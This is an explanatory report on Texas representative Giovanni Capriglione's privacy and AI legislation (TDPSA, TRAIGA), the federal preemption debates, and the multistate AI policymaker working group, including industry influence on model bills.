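# Giovanni Capriglione's approach to AI governance and the multistate AI policymaker working group

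## Who is Giovanni Capriglione, and what did the Texas privacy laws establish?

Giovanni Capriglione is a Republican member of the Texas House of Representatives and the main House author of two state technology laws. The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act of 2023 (TDPSA) governs how businesses handle personal data, and the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 (TRAIGA) governs some uses of AI. Capriglione also sat on the steering committee of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group (the working group), a bipartisan forum where state legislators, staff and officials shared ideas and drafts on AI. The privacy law already contained several of the legal mechanisms used in the later AI bills.

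Capriglione studied physics at Worcester Polytechnic Institute and earned an MBA at Santa Clara University. He worked for computer engineering companies and in private equity, and entered the Texas House in January 2013. His district covers Keller, Colleyville and parts of neighbouring suburbs (KERA News, 2026). He has chaired the Innovation and Technology Caucus and the Delivery of Government Efficiency Committee, and through the committee he helped set up the Texas Cyber Command (Texas Tribune, 2025). In July 2025 he announced that he would not run again. His term ends in January 2027, and voters have elected Armin Mizani, who was mayor of Keller when he entered the race, to succeed him.

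The Texas legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, for 140 days starting in January. Unless the governor calls a special session, a bill that fails in May cannot be considered again for about a year and a half.

### Terms that recur in the bills

State laws on one subject form a patchwork when they differ enough to make compliance across state lines costly or contradictory. The Texas Lawbook counts nineteen states with a general consumer privacy law. Many of these laws are similar, but a company still has to work out which states' thresholds it meets and which definitions apply.

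Under attorney general enforcement, the state's chief legal officer brings cases under the law. A private right of action lets individuals sue as well, which business groups usually oppose because it leads to more lawsuits. A cure period gives a business a set time to fix a violation before the state can penalise it.

The AI bills distinguish between developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them. A software company that sells a program for ranking job applicants is a developer, and an employer that runs the program is a deployer. A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's access to things like work, housing, credit, insurance or health care. An AI system is high-risk if it makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in making it. The ranking program would normally count as high-risk, unlike the employer's spam filter.

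### The privacy bill of 2019

Capriglione first tried to pass a general privacy law in 2019, with House Bill 4390. Amendments in both chambers reduced it to an update of data breach rules and a council to study privacy (IAPP, 2019). A competing bill by the Democrat Trey Martinez Fischer received a hearing but did not advance.

Much of Texas business had opposed House Bill 4390. The witness list in the House Research Organization's *Creating the Texas Privacy Protection Advisory Council* (2019) names the Computing Technology Industry Association, the Texas Association of Business and the Texas Technology Consortium among those who testified against it. AT&T, the trade group TechNet, and associations of retailers, manufacturers, insurers and landlords also registered opposition. The Texas Bankers Association spoke in favour. The list gives no reasons, so it shows how broad the opposition was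 but not which clause provoked it. The committee approved a reduced version by seven votes to none.

The surviving provisions of House Bill 4390 were modest. Texas law had required companies to disclose a breach "as quickly as possible"; the bill set a deadline of 60 days and required a report to the attorney general when a breach affected at least 250 Texans. The council, made up of legislators, industry representatives and two privacy specialists from nonprofits or universities, had until September 2020 to compare privacy laws in Texas, other states and abroad and to recommend changes. IAPP expected the recommendations to inform a bill in January 2021, but Texas did not pass a general privacy law until the legislative session after that.

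### A Virginia law with Texas changes

In 2023 Capriglione filed House Bill 1844 and then carried House Bill 4, the version that passed. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023), Congress had set no robust rules and states were setting their own, so the bill was intended to give Texas consumers useful rights while seeking "interoperability with other states to minimize compliance costs for businesses." In other words, Texas would address the patchwork of state rules by starting from a law that companies already followed.

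That law was Virginia's. Capriglione's office prepared a comparison sheet, *Texas Data Privacy and Security Act vs. Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act*, which explains each substantive difference between House Bill 1844, as filed, and the Virginia law. The enacted House Bill 4 kept most of those differences, a few in altered form.

One concerned the definition of consent. After Virginia passed its law, the office wrote, many companies designed screens that steered people towards giving away the most data. The Texas definition therefore excludes agreement obtained through such "dark patterns", acceptance of broad terms of use, and merely closing a pop-up. House Bill 4 kept these exclusions. The office noted similar language in the Colorado and Connecticut laws, whose sponsors included Robert Rodriguez and James Maroney, later Capriglione's colleagues in the working group.

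The office also broadened the definition of a sale. Virginia's law covered an "exchange" of personal data for money, and stakeholders feared that companies would dispute what "exchange" meant or would trade data for favours instead of cash. The Texas law covers "sharing, disclosing, or transferring" data for money "or other valuable consideration", and that wording passed unchanged.

The filed bill, House Bill 1844, listed pseudonymous data as personal data. Such data carry a code in place of a name, with the key to the code stored separately. The enacted bill, House Bill 4, counts them as personal data only when a business combines them with information that reasonably links them to a person.

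Two further changes affect which companies the law covers. Virginia's law applies to businesses that operate in the state or make products "targeted to" its residents, whereas Texas covers products "consumed by" its residents. The office feared that companies would try to avoid the law under Virginia's wording by citing a 2002 federal appeals ruling in favour of a Georgia internet provider that had not aimed its business at Maryland. The office also dropped Virginia's numerical thresholds, which stakeholders had called arbitrary, and exempted small businesses as the federal Small Business Administration defines them. Byte Back (2023), a privacy law blog, called this the most significant difference from the nine state laws passed before it.

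The TDPSA would cover a large retailer that handles the data of only 20,000 consumers in Texas and 20,000 in Virginia, but Virginia's law would not. Virginia's law applies only to a business that handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers in a year, or at least 25,000 if it also earns more than half its gross revenue from selling data. The TDPSA applies because the retailer does business in Texas, processes personal data and is too big to be a small business. Conversely, a thirty-person app company with 150,000 users in each state meets Virginia's threshold but will probably count as a small business in Texas. Its one main duty under the TDPSA would then be to obtain consent before selling sensitive data.

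Finally, the office added a clause that overrides city and county rules on processing personal data, and House Bill 4 kept it. Capriglione thus applied the argument against a patchwork of laws within Texas as well as between states.

The House passed the bill 146–0 in April 2023. A conference committee then reconciled the two chambers' versions, and in late May the Senate approved the final bill 31–0 and the House 144–0. The law took effect on July 1, 2024.

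### How the TDPSA works

The *Texas Data Privacy and Security Act* (2023) places most duties on the "controller", the business that decides why and how to process personal data. A "processor" handles data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions.

A Texas consumer can ask a controller whether it holds data about them, and can obtain, correct or delete that data. Consumers can also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and some profiling. The controller has 45 days to respond, which it can extend once by another 45, and must answer at least two requests a year free of charge. If it refuses a request, it must offer an appeal, and if it rejects the appeal, it must direct the consumer to the attorney general's complaint page. Consumers cannot waive these rights by contract.

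Since January 2025, consumers have also been able to opt out of advertising and sales automatically, for example through a browser setting. In keeping with the aim of interoperability, a controller may ignore these automatic requests if it does not already process similar ones to comply with another state's law.

Consumers thus have to object to the use of most data, but the controller needs their consent before using sensitive data. Sensitive data include information that reveals race, religion, a health diagnosis, sexuality or immigration status; biometric data used to identify someone; and a person's location to within 1,750 feet. Federal rules on parental consent apply to data from a child known to be under 13.

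Some duties apply whether or not anyone makes a request. A controller must collect only the data it reasonably needs for the purposes it has disclosed, protect that data, and publish a clear privacy notice. If it sells sensitive data, the notice must include the sentence "We may sell your sensitive personal data."

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which expressly rules out a private right of action. Before suing, the attorney general must send written notice identifying the provisions at issue and wait 30 days. A business can avoid a lawsuit by curing the violation in that time, but it must supply documents showing how it did so, notify the affected consumer if it has their contact details, and change its internal policies if necessary. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, told IAPP that this was a much higher burden than just notifying the attorney general of a cure.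 The cure provision has no expiry date. A business that fails to cure faces a penalty of up to $7,500 per violation.

### Automated decisions under the privacy law

When House Bill 4 first passed the House, Capriglione told an Austin television station that "hundreds of companies gather facts about you, make predictions about your behavior" and offer the data to others, IAPP reported. Two provisions of the TDPSA deal with such predictions, so Texas had a partial law on automated decisions two years before TRAIGA.

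The opt-out from profiling is the more direct provision. The enacted text defines profiling as solely automated processing that evaluates or predicts things like a person's finances, health, reliability or movements. Consumers can opt out when it is used in decisions to grant or deny them credit, housing, insurance, health care, education, employment or basic necessities. That list closely resembles the consequential decisions covered by the later AI bills.

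The other provision requires a controller to write a data protection assessment for profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of deceptive treatment, unlawful disparate impact, financial or physical injury, or similar harm. The controller must weigh the benefits of the processing against the risks to consumers, taking account of any safeguards. The assessment is confidential, but the attorney general can demand it during an investigation.

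Both provisions have large gaps. The word "solely" lets a company argue that a system falls outside the definition if an employee signs off on its output. The act also exempts financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, health care entities subject to federal privacy rules, and data about job applicants used in that context. It therefore doesn't cover many of the organisations and records involved in lending, medicine and hiring, even though all three are on its list of important decisions.

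### Enforcement up to 2026

A month before the TDPSA took effect, Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general, set up a team to enforce it and other privacy laws (The Texas Tribune, 2024). The Texas Attorney General reports that by July 2025 its office had issued dozens of violation notices under the act and received more than 2,000 privacy complaints through a new online portal. These figures do not measure how many companies changed their practices. In December 2024, Paxton also opened investigations of 15 technology and AI companies, including Character.AI and Discord. The investigations fall under both the TDPSA and a state law on children's online safety, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations*.

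Texas filed the first lawsuit on January 13, 2025. The complaint accuses the insurer Allstate and subsidiaries, several of them named Arity, of developing software that gathered driving data without proper consent and licensing that software to third parties (Byte Back, 2025). No state attorney general had previously sued under a comprehensive privacy law, according to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025).

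In April 2025 a trial judge ruled that Texas could not sue Allstate Corp. or Arity 875 LLC in its courts. Allstate Corp. was neither headquartered nor incorporated in the state, and the judge found that Arity also lacked a meaningful presence there, as Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025) reported. The state appealed, and the Texas Attorney General's *Motion for Substitution of Lead Counsel* (2025) still listed other Allstate companies as defendants that December. Appeals judges seemed divided over Arity at a hearing in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). The dispute shows a limit of the "consumed by" wording, since a court must still decide whether it has jurisdiction over out-of-state companies even when a statute covers them.

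Several of Paxton's later cases relied on an older law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Texas Border Business' *Paxton Takes Legal Action Against Chinese Companies Violating Texans’ Privacy Rights* describes TDPSA notices to the router maker TP-Link, Alibaba and others. But Paxton's later suit against TP-Link sought up to $10,000 per violation under the deceptive practices law, Bloomberg Government's *TP-Link Sued by Texas in First of Several China Spying Suits* reported. His May 2026 suit against Netflix over data collection used the same law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Netflix Sold Users’ Data, Texas AG Says in Suit* (2026). In October, Paxton sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws over its safety marketing and its treatment of young users (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). The higher penalty may explain part of this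 preference, and the TDPSA's mandatory cure period may explain more.

The attorney general alone enforces the law, so an election can change how it works in practice even if its text stays the same. Evans (2026), in *Texas election results*, reported that Democrats won the attorney general's office, the governorship and the Texas House in November 2026. The incoming attorney general and governor have promised more industry regulation and consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*.

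### From a privacy council to an AI council

In the session that produced the TDPSA, Capriglione also carried House Bill 2060, which created an advisory council to study the AI systems that state agencies used. Agencies had to give the council an inventory of their automated decision systems, and the council had to report before the 2025 session. In December 2024 Capriglione filed House Bill 1709, the first version of TRAIGA. Texas Scorecard reported that the bill would require companies to disclose their use of AI and would set guidelines against bias.

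Texas created a study council on privacy in 2019 and passed a statute in 2023, then followed the same sequence for AI in 2023 and 2025. But in 2019 Capriglione had asked for a full privacy law and got a council instead, whereas House Bill 2060, which created the AI council, was a study bill from the start. That council examined the government's own systems, while House Bill 1709 extended well into private business. Moving from council to statute took half as long for AI as for privacy, and Capriglione later cited the late start on privacy as a reason for states to act sooner on AI.

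## Why does Capriglione want states to regulate AI?

Capriglione set out most of his case on May 14, 2024, in slides for companies and other groups with a stake in the coming Texas bill. The slides, *AI Stakeholder Meeting* (2024), include a page headed "Why must Texas act?" and another on why AI needs a regulatory framework. He developed the argument in panels and interviews over the following year.

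### Congress and the delay on privacy

The first answer on the "Why must Texas act?" page is "We know the federal government cannot and will not act." Thirteen months later, Capriglione put it more mildly to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, saying that members of Congress "have not really been able to work on super complicated, technical things" and get them passed. He said they were still a long way from a law that would protect his constituents.

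Congress has been able to legislate on at least one AI-related harm. In spring 2025 it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans knowingly publishing intimate images without consent and requires social media platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025). But that harm is widely condemned, and the law doesn't cover AI in hiring or lending, the kind of use that most concerned Capriglione in 2024.

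His second argument is that states acted too late on privacy. "We waited 30 years for comprehensive privacy legislation and regretted it," Capriglione wrote in the slides. He told IAPP in June 2025 that states were exploring AI rules partly because they recognised how late they had been on privacy. He did not say in the slides what harm the delay had done. The delay came from opposition as well as inattention, since much of Texas business had opposed his 2019 bill. Starting early doesn't remove such opposition, but it gives a legislator more sessions to overcome it.

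### One bill with predictable rules

Capriglione also argued that "AI threats are too serious to piecemeal a solution." He wrote that without a comprehensive bill, smaller bills and local legislation would create "patchwork regulations". His framework therefore had state law override local rules, as the TDPSA did.

Two weeks earlier, Lucas Hansen had given the opposite advice to a House committee that Capriglione chaired. Hansen, co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates how people can misuse AI, encouraged piecemeal measures that help even if they don't solve the whole problem. For example, a forger can defeat watermarks on AI images, but it takes time and money. The Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies' *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024) summarises the testimony. California took a similar approach that year,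 when its governor vetoed a broad AI bill and signed 18 narrower ones, according to Brookings. Narrow laws suit a distinct harm such as deepfakes, but the case for a single law is better for discrimination, because similar software can rank job applicants, borrowers and tenants, and separate bills would have to define the same duties several times.

Another claim in the slides is that "regulatory certainty brings investment & order". In January 2024 Capriglione had asked for written comments on AI regulation and received 47 responses from businesses, trade associations, consumer groups, nonprofits and academics. According to Capriglione's summary, the respondents agreed that the rules should cover only high-risk uses, that one agency should enforce them, and that the rules should follow the voluntary risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.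 They disagreed about which uses were high-risk and who should bear the burden of compliance. Investors would want to know both, so the agreement gave them less certainty than it seemed to.

Clear rules can also be expensive to follow. House Bill 1709, the first version of TRAIGA, would have required companies using high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. Dean W. Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, wrote that advanced language models undergo such modifications almost monthly (Meyer, 2025, *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*).

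Capriglione's fifth argument is about fairness between companies. At a news conference in April 2024, he said the purpose of the legislators' frameworks was "to protect the good actors and to punish bad actors", according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers call out tech industry lobbying on AI regulation*. In 2025, he gave IAPP the example of an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denies policies to 5,000 homeowners. The insurer could be liable for every denial, but "as long as they fix the problem, they'll avoid penalties." This protects companies that make honest mistakes, but also careless ones that don't check their software until they get a letter from the attorney general.

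### Which harms he stresses

The slides list six threats: AI could erode people's autonomy, discriminate against them, expose their private data, cause "the loss of truth", disrupt the economy and endanger national security. Most of the proposed rules address the first four. To protect autonomy, Capriglione would have banned AI that manipulates people to circumvent their free will or exploits their vulnerabilities. To address discrimination and privacy, he would have required companies to assess the risks of high-risk systems and notify consumers. To address the loss of truth, he would have required disclosure of AI-generated campaign material and made social media companies remove deepfakes they knew to be illegal.

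Economic disruption got much less attention. The slides propose training and degree programmes but no limits on replacing workers. On national security, Capriglione wrote that "we must meet the threat our adversaries are posing", and he wanted developers of general-purpose models to disclose whether their training data came from adversarial nations.

Capriglione barely mentioned catastrophic risk from advanced models. One slide covers "Models With Systemic Risk", which it defines as models that outperform the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their developers would have had to identify themselves and report each year on additional safety measures, including cybersecurity. Capriglione did not say on the slide what disaster the measures should prevent.

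The report of the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies, which he submitted two days after the meeting, is more explicit. Its introduction calls AI "dangerous", and it reproduces a NIST list of risks that begins with easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also quotes Hansen's warning that a skilled attacker could do "an immense amount of damage". However, the committee wrote that including a viewpoint did not mean endorsing it. Capriglione thus knew of these risks and once proposed a reporting duty for the most capable models, but he did not base his case for state action on such risks. House Bill 1709 likewise focused on discrimination, and Meyer contrasted it with the vetoed California bill, which dealt with catastrophic risks to life and property.

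### The case for one national rule

In January 2025, Hodan Omaar called House Bill 1709 "state-level overreach". Omaar works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders include Alphabet and Microsoft. Omaar told Meyer that federal and state discrimination laws already applied to AI, so the bill would add a third layer. Omaar argued that broad measures of this kind, "if needed, should be handled at the federal level", and that a patchwork of state mandates could derail a national approach.

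The point about existing law has some official support. According to Brookings, New Jersey's attorney general issued guidance in January 2025 that the state's discrimination law covers automated decision tools. But Omaar's two points support different conclusions. If existing laws are enough, neither Congress nor Texas needs a new one, and otherwise someone has to explain what should protect people until Congress acts.

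Texas Policy Research, a group that favours limited government, has made the fuller case against state rules. It argues that a patchwork favours incumbents, because large companies can afford lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules and small ones can't. Its *Texas AI Regulation and the Case for Federal Preemption* also argues that a single large state can set a standard for the whole country, because developers elsewhere have to meet it. That second point is hard for Capriglione to answer, since voters in other states have no say in what the Texas legislature does.

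The group's main example is weaker. Texas Policy Research's *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws* describes House Bill 149, the version of TRAIGA that passed, as imposing heavy documentation requirements on developers and deployers. Robert Brown, the Latham & Watkins lawyer, told IAPP that many of the final bill's requirements apply only to government agencies and that its effect on private companies would be limited. The complaint about paperwork fits House Bill 1709 much better. The group has better support for its point about the cost to taxpayers, which the state's budget board estimated at about $25 million over two years, with 20 new employees.

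### The 2025 moratorium

A moratorium that the House Energy and Commerce Committee put in the federal budget bill in May 2025 would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Capriglione told IAPP the following month that the proposals were too vague and too restrictive. He said the unclear text might stop cities from approving data centres and that, whatever the final wording, the result would be "thousands of court cases".

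The wording partly supports him. Brookings quotes a definition that covers any process derived from "statistical modeling" whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision. An ordinary credit score could meet that description. The danger to data centres looks more remote, because the provisions Brookings summarises concern the design, performance, documentation and civil liability of AI systems, not land use. Nobody can check the forecast about court cases, but such a wide definition would surely have produced many. For TRAIGA itself, the problem was the moratorium's breadth rather than its vagueness. Brown told IAPP that "there's really no version of this bill that could survive" it.

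Capriglione told Senator John Cornyn and the staff of Senator Ted Cruz, both Texas Republicans, that he opposed the moratorium. Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and led the push for the moratorium. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on July 1, 2025, as Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* reported.

Senators were less opposed to a moratorium than the margin suggests. Republicans had been divided for weeks, and the provision lost its last chance when a compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee failed. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the text, and Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who supported a moratorium, called the final version "simply not workable", a complaint about drafting similar to Capriglione's.

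That day, Capriglione told Privacy Daily that everybody now realised "how close to impossible it would be to create a federal AI model". The vote doesn't show that, because senators had rejected a ban on state rules that came with no federal rules to replace them. They might divide differently on a bill that supplied such rules.

### Does inaction by Congress justify any state law?

If Congress leaves some uses of AI unregulated, a state has a reason to regulate them, but that reason doesn't determine what the state's law should require. Omaar could accept everything Capriglione says about Congress and still object to a Texas law that no other state would copy.

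Capriglione seems to favor laws that other states can match. He based the TDPSA on Virginia's law to limit compliance costs, and in his slides he warns against a patchwork inside Texas. At a panel in late 2024, he said the ultimate goal was a model that other Republican states could follow, The Dallas Express reported. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a state law that burdened outside AI developers to give local ones an advantage would probably fail under the constitutional doctrine known as the dormant commerce clause, but the best-known state AI laws would probably survive a challenge. The Constitution therefore usually leaves states to decide as a matter of policy whether to pass AI laws that no other state copies.

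Overriding cities while resisting an override by Congress may seem inconsistent. The best defence is that Texas offered a state law in place of local rules, whereas the moratorium offered nothing in place of state rules. Someone who relies on that defence has less reason to oppose a federal law with real protections.

State privacy laws are mixed evidence that states will pass similar laws on their own. Many of these laws are similar, but even the Texas law and the Virginia law it was modeled on cover different companies. The similarity is also partly due to Texas acting late enough to have nine earlier laws to compare. It had fewer to compare on AI, where it was only the fourth state to pass a law that applies across industries, by IAPP's count. Capriglione wants states to act early and to pass matching laws, but acting early makes matching harder, at least at first.

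In early 2025, state AI bills seemed to be converging. Pluribus News reported measures similar to Colorado's in more than a dozen states. But Capriglione then replaced House Bill 1709 with the narrower House Bill 149, and Virginia's governor vetoed that state's bill. Capriglione told IAPP that Colorado regulates high-risk uses, while Texas aims to prevent and respond to harm from misuse. A company can comply with both approaches but has to learn two different sets of requirements.

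### Federal moves since July 2025

In December 2025 Republicans in Congress failed to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order instead. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" ones, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money. The order cannot by itself override any state law, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* criticised Trump for going after state laws well before a durable federal framework existed.

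In November, nine Republican and seven Democratic Texas state senators had already written to Cruz and Cornyn in defence of the Texas law, citing child sexual abuse material, privacy and discrimination. According to Texas Policy Research, they also warned of rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence, a risk that Capriglione had hardly mentioned. Angela Paxton, the Republican who led the group, shared his view of Washington, saying in Route Fifty's *Texas lawmakers from both parties oppose Trump’s order targeting state AI laws* (2025) that "it's hard for Congress to do stuff".

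The order threatened Texas less than Colorado. Trump singled out Colorado's law, which defines discrimination by its effects, while Texas's House Bill 149 requires intent. The order also exempts laws on child safety and on a state's own use of AI. In Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026), Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, said in February that the administration was more likely to use such threats against Democratic states. Texas could still lose $1.27 billion in approved broadband funding.

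Capriglione objected to the moratorium before any of the 2026 proposals existed, and not all of his objections apply equally to them. Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmakers Respond to Trump’s Proposed National AI Framework* reported that the 2026 White House framework would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but leave states in charge of zoning for AI infrastructure. Keeping zoning with the states addresses his worry about data centres, but his worry about litigation remains because courts would have to decide which burdens are undue.

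In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft that would override state laws for three years instead of ten, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Kelley (2026) noted in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

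By September, Cruz was negotiating a Senate bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. The bill would at least replace state rules with federal ones, but those would cover the risks that Capriglione has stressed least. If the override extended to state laws on discrimination or manipulation, Texans could lose those protections without gaining a federal equivalent. As of mid-September 2026, the senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

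## What did the multistate working group do, and why did its convener leave?

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, started the working group so that state legislators would know what AI laws their counterparts elsewhere were drafting. Without that knowledge, states can hardly pass similar laws.

### From privacy bills to AI

Maroney got the idea while working on Connecticut's privacy law, which passed in 2022. He began talking to Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic state senator who was working on Colorado's, and found it useful to trade both expertise and tactics for passing a bill. He said at a conference covered by IAPP (2023) that, as a state legislator, you "get in your own state silo".

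Accounts differ on when the group started. In an open letter that IAPP published in December 2024, members wrote that they had worked together since 2022. According to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*, Maroney first mentioned his plan in May 2023, and more than 60 lawmakers began meeting that September. Both dates can be right if 2022 refers to work on privacy bills. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* describes Maroney as leading a multistate effort to harmonise privacy bills, which he then repeated for AI.

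It is also unclear how often the group met. IAPP described its meetings as "biweekly" in 2023, and Pluribus News called them "bimonthly" a year later. Both words are ambiguous, so the group may have kept meeting about every two weeks, or it may have slowed to every two months as it grew.

In late 2023 Maroney counted about 100 lawmakers and staff from almost 30 states in the working group. By October 2024 it had more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2024), the Washington think tank that convened it. Outsiders could not check that figure or work out the balance between the parties. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Ted Cruz complained that FPF refused to name any members except those on the steering committee.

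### How the group worked

Any state legislator, public official or member of their staff could join the working group. Maroney chaired its steering committee, which had eleven members: seven Democratic legislators, three Republican ones and an official from California's privacy regulator. The Republicans were Capriglione, Shelley Hughes of Alaska and Fiona McFarland of Florida. The committee chose the topics and the Future of Privacy Forum helped it find speakers, as explained in the forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*.

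Meetings alternated between "open" sessions, where invited outside experts gave briefings and joined the discussion, and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. The public could not attend either kind. All sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets people use what they hear but not attribute it to anyone. FPF described a stricter version, under which participants did not share details of the conversations even with other FPF staff. The group had no dealings with FPF's member companies unless the committee invited one of their experts to speak.

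Maroney told IAPP's conference that many members had no background in technology, which made the briefings important. A former Microsoft employee and a lawyer in the group helped the others with the harder points. Members also looked at which existing laws had worked, and Maroney suggested Connecticut's law and a New York bill on deepfakes as templates.

Maroney's main practical aim was for states to share definitions. Two states might define a consequential decision in the same words, while one requires an annual assessment of the software and the other requires only a notice to job applicants. An employer in both states would still have two sets of duties, but it would only have to work out once whether its hiring software falls under the laws. Maroney thought states could agree on such concepts early and still write their own bills. This goal is more modest than a uniform law, and easier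 to reach among legislators who disagree about how strict the rules should be.

The group had no official bill, and no member had to support another's. Some of its leading members, however, were writing bills for others to adapt. FPF said that the group did not aim to advance specific policies, though individual members might file bills or release model drafts, and that such a draft did not imply endorsement by anyone else. The signers of the open letter were a little more ambitious, writing that they were "working together on legislation for 2025" and planned to release draft models by early January, but they repeated the disclaimer.

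### The April 2024 news conference

On April 18, 2024, Maroney, Capriglione, Rodriguez, Hughes and two other legislators held an online news conference to defend state regulation of AI. Maroney told Pluribus News that lobbyists had obtained the link and filled the virtual room. Todd Jones, a Georgia Republican who was supposed to speak, couldn't get in.

Capriglione said he was "incredibly dismayed" that several companies that had told him in 2023 they wanted state rules were now fighting them. He had not yet filed a broad bill to regulate companies' use of AI, so he was presumably talking about opposition to bills in other states. A company can want state rules and still oppose a particular bill, but a week earlier a lobbyist for the Consumer Technology Association, an electronics trade group, had sent Maroney a proposed rewrite of his bill that kept only the section on election deepfakes.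 The association said it wanted Congress to pass uniform rules because a patchwork of state laws would hurt small companies.

Capriglione and Michelle Maldonado, a Virginia Democrat, also advised lobbyists not to ask for exemptions for their own industries. Capriglione's privacy law had exempted many financial and health care businesses, so lobbyists had some reason to think asking would work.

The legislators also faced criticism from people who wanted stricter rules. Labour unions and academics objected that the Colorado and Connecticut bills relied on companies to report discrimination by their own systems, according to Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues (2024) in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes*. The Colorado branch of the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, opposed that state's bill outright. Hughes answered that legislatures can amend a law after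 they pass it.

### The open letter

The group's most formal joint statement was its open letter of December 12, 2024, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (IAPP, 2024). Sixty-two legislators from 32 states signed it, including nine of the eleven steering committee members. Capriglione was the only signer from Texas.

The signers wrote that they shared three beliefs:

- State AI policy should start from strong consumer privacy laws.
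- People have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about them.
- Humans must be able to oversee systems that make important decisions or manage critical infrastructure.

Capriglione could easily sign the letter. Texas already had a privacy law, and the signers made his argument about delay, noting that Congress had passed its last major privacy law in 1998. But the three beliefs are broad enough to fit very different bills, because they don't specify who should enforce the rules, whether individuals can sue, or whether a company breaks the law by causing a discriminatory result or only by intending one. The signers mentioned bias as a risk, but none of the beliefs covers discrimination, the main subject of the bills that Maroney and Rodriguez were promoting.

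### The January 2025 feedback sessions

On January 27, 2025, the group held two public sessions on two draft bills. Each session lasted two hours and was streamed on YouTube. One draft was a framework for high-risk AI based on the work of Maroney and Rodriguez. The other was Capriglione's House Bill 1709, the first version of TRAIGA. The group asked speakers to identify particular provisions they objected to, suggest changes and compare the two drafts.

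The programme, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (2025), lists fifteen speakers. Eight came from technology companies or their trade groups, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the human resources software company Workday. Five came from the AFL-CIO and from consumer or digital rights groups. The other two came from Duke University and the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. Each had five minutes to speak and up to ten for questions. The chair chose the speakers, some by lottery from people who had asked to take part.

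Companies thus had more places than their critics, but the critics were heard on both drafts. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* describes testimony in which the federation criticised overly broad exemptions and called for a private right of action and more money for enforcement. The federation also objected to broad affirmative defences, which let a company escape liability by proving, for example, that it followed a recognised standard.

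### Did industry write the bills?

At the news conference Maroney had complained about articles that accused him and Capriglione of promoting "industry-written bills". The best evidence for the accusation comes from The Record, which obtained a confidential model bill that Workday had been circulating and found closely similar language in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

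One borrowed clause limited the rules to tools designed, marketed or modified to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision. An employer whose software had ranked a thousand applicants could argue that the law did not apply because a recruiter made the final choice. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions controlled by AI from those in which an informed person remains accountable. The company had a direct interest in the issue because Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, was suing it, alleging that its hiring software discriminated. Workday said the suit had no merit.

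Maroney acknowledged to The Record that Workday executives had sent him their model and that he had considered its ideas. At the time, the Connecticut bill contained key language that matched the model almost word for word.

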